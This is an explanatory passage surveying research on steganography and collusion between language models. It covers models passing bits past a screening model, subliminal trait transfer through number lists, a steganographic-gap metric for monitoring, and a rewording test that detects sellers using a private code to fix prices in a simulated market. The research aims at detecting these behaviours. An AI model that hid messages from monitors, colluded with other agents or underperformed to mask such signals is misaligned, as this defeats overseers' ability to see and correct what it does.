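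In a smaller test with 30 pairs, the researchers told the first copy to steer the second towards the wrong word. When the signal also had to get past the screening model, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on every pair, Qwen 3.6 Plus on 40% and GPT-OSS-120B on 23%, compared with 25% by chance. Each trial conveys only one bit, so even a perfect score doesn't show that copies could pass a longer message.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

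Numbers can also carry a trait from one model to another without anyone sending a message. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated part of their work and extended it.

The experiment begins with a "teacher" model that has a trait, such as a preference for pandas. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers remove any output that refers to the trait. They train a "student", which starts as the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining continuations. A control student trains on lists from a model without the trait. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

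With Qwen2.5-7B, students often came to share the teacher's preference. The largest effects involved politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that favoured him. But Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on lists from teachers that loved those animals, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

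The lists looked alike. Both the panda-loving teacher and the control model favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. Given one list from each, a simple statistical classifier would have identified the teacher's only 53% of the time.

A difference too small to see in one list can still matter over thousands. In Cachin's terms, if the lists are independent and each contributes 0.001 bits of relative entropy, 10,000 lists add up to 10 bits. The classifier was simple, and a better one might have found more.

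### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues argued that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights, and they didn't find it between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small base models, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table shows the median increase in that probability among those students.

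| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The trait can pass between different models, but the effect is usually much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. After training, the student named cats, dogs and tigers no more often than before.

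The advantage of a shared base model may also depend on the training method. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities rather than its finished lists, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

How often the teacher picked each number was enough to carry part of the trait. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger assistants also found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. In some models, then, a trait can show up as a slight change in how often each number is picked, but in others the order of the numbers seems to matter more.

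### How this differs from a message

In subliminal learning, training the student to imitate the teacher's lists changes its weights, and the trait changes along with them. The student doesn't decode a message, which would need a sender who chooses its content and a receiver who knows the code.

The traits that pass to the student are also hard to control. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, reports that students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and that their preference for these often increased more than their preference for the favourite itself.

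The results for different number ranges suggest the same thing. The effect grew stronger for nearly every animal when the lists contained only single digits. Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected a smaller range to weaken it, since a single digit has at most 3.32 bits of entropy and a number from 0 to 999 has up to 9.97. They suggest that using fewer different tokens concentrates the teacher's influence.

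A trait can even pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this happened through the scores a judge model gave to a student's answers, but only for some traits and students.

The risk is therefore greatest when developers train one model on another's output or scores. A monitor that only reads a worker's output isn't training on it, so these experiments don't show that it would pick up the worker's traits.

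### Measuring what only the receiver can use

Cachin's test requires knowing what ordinary output looks like. An overseer can estimate this for random numbers by sending the same prompt many times. Estimating it for a model's written reasoning is much harder, because the overseer must already know which examples contain no hidden message.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, avoid this problem by measuring how useful a text is to different readers. They give a task to a receiver, which may know the code, and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each does the task with and without the text. The steganographic gap is

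gap = (receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a score that is 1 if only the receiver benefits and 0 if both benefit equally.

Current models have only limited steganographic ability, so the researchers created artificial cases. In one, they trained models to use private codewords while tracking a series of coin flips. The text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the accuracy of a sentinel that knew half the codewords by 37 points, so the gap was 15 points and the score was 0.29. With a sentinel that knew none of the codewords, the score was 0.92. Giving sentinels more time to reason about the text reduced the gap, because they worked out the code more often.

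The result depends on the task the overseer chooses. When the researchers scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable, the gap was near zero if the task was to solve the original problem, but large if the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

The method also doesn't count a code that everyone can read. In one test, the style of a model's summaries of loan applications revealed the decision. An ordinary model and the trained one both used the style to predict the decision with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A code that two copies arrived at through shared habits could give the same result if the sentinel could also easily read it.

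A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone hid a message deliberately, since a weak sentinel may fail to understand a difficult text, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels of different ability. A receiver could hide the gap by doing badly on purpose, and the method misses a message that affects behaviour only after the test ends.

### Comparing the partner with an outsider

During the Second World War, US postal censors sometimes reworded telegrams in case they contained hidden messages. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The reply suggests that the choice of word was a signal, since an innocent reader would hardly have cared about the difference.

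Denamganaï's test uses the same idea. It replays a logged prompt to the suspected partner, once with the original message and once with a reworded version with the same meaning, and measures how much the partner's actions change. It repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that lacks the partner's private instructions and notes. The score is the change in the partner's actions minus the change in the outsider's, after subtracting the variation that occurs when the message stays the same.

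The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In some markets, one seller used a private code in the wording of its messages to tell another seller whether to keep or lower its price. Each condition had ten markets. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether any sellers were colluding.

| Condition | Partner–outsider score | Markets the reader flagged (of 10) |
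|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | 10 |
| Private code | 0.59 | 6 |
| Private code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 | 9 |
| Private code, stated intention disagrees | 0.53 | 9 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets. A score of 0.59 means that rewording the message shifted 59 percentage points more probability between actions for the partner than for the outsider. The 95% interval for this score was 0.41 to 0.75, and every condition without a code had a score close to zero.

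The reader flagged nearly every market because the other sellers often discussed prices openly. When it read only the messages of the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. It could not pick out the markets with a code in either case.

These results come from one model and an easy case. A script wrote the sender's messages, and the partner's instructions explained the code, so the experiment doesn't show that models would invent such a code themselves. The sellers also didn't know about the test and couldn't adapt to it. If a code came from habits that all copies of the model share, the outsider might react to it too, which would lower the score. Denamganaï proposes also using an outsider from another developer to check for this.

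The test can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning instead of its wording. It therefore misses a signal hidden in a random number, because any rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the number. An overseer could replace the number with a fresh random one and compare how the partner and the outsider react, but Denamganaï didn't test this.
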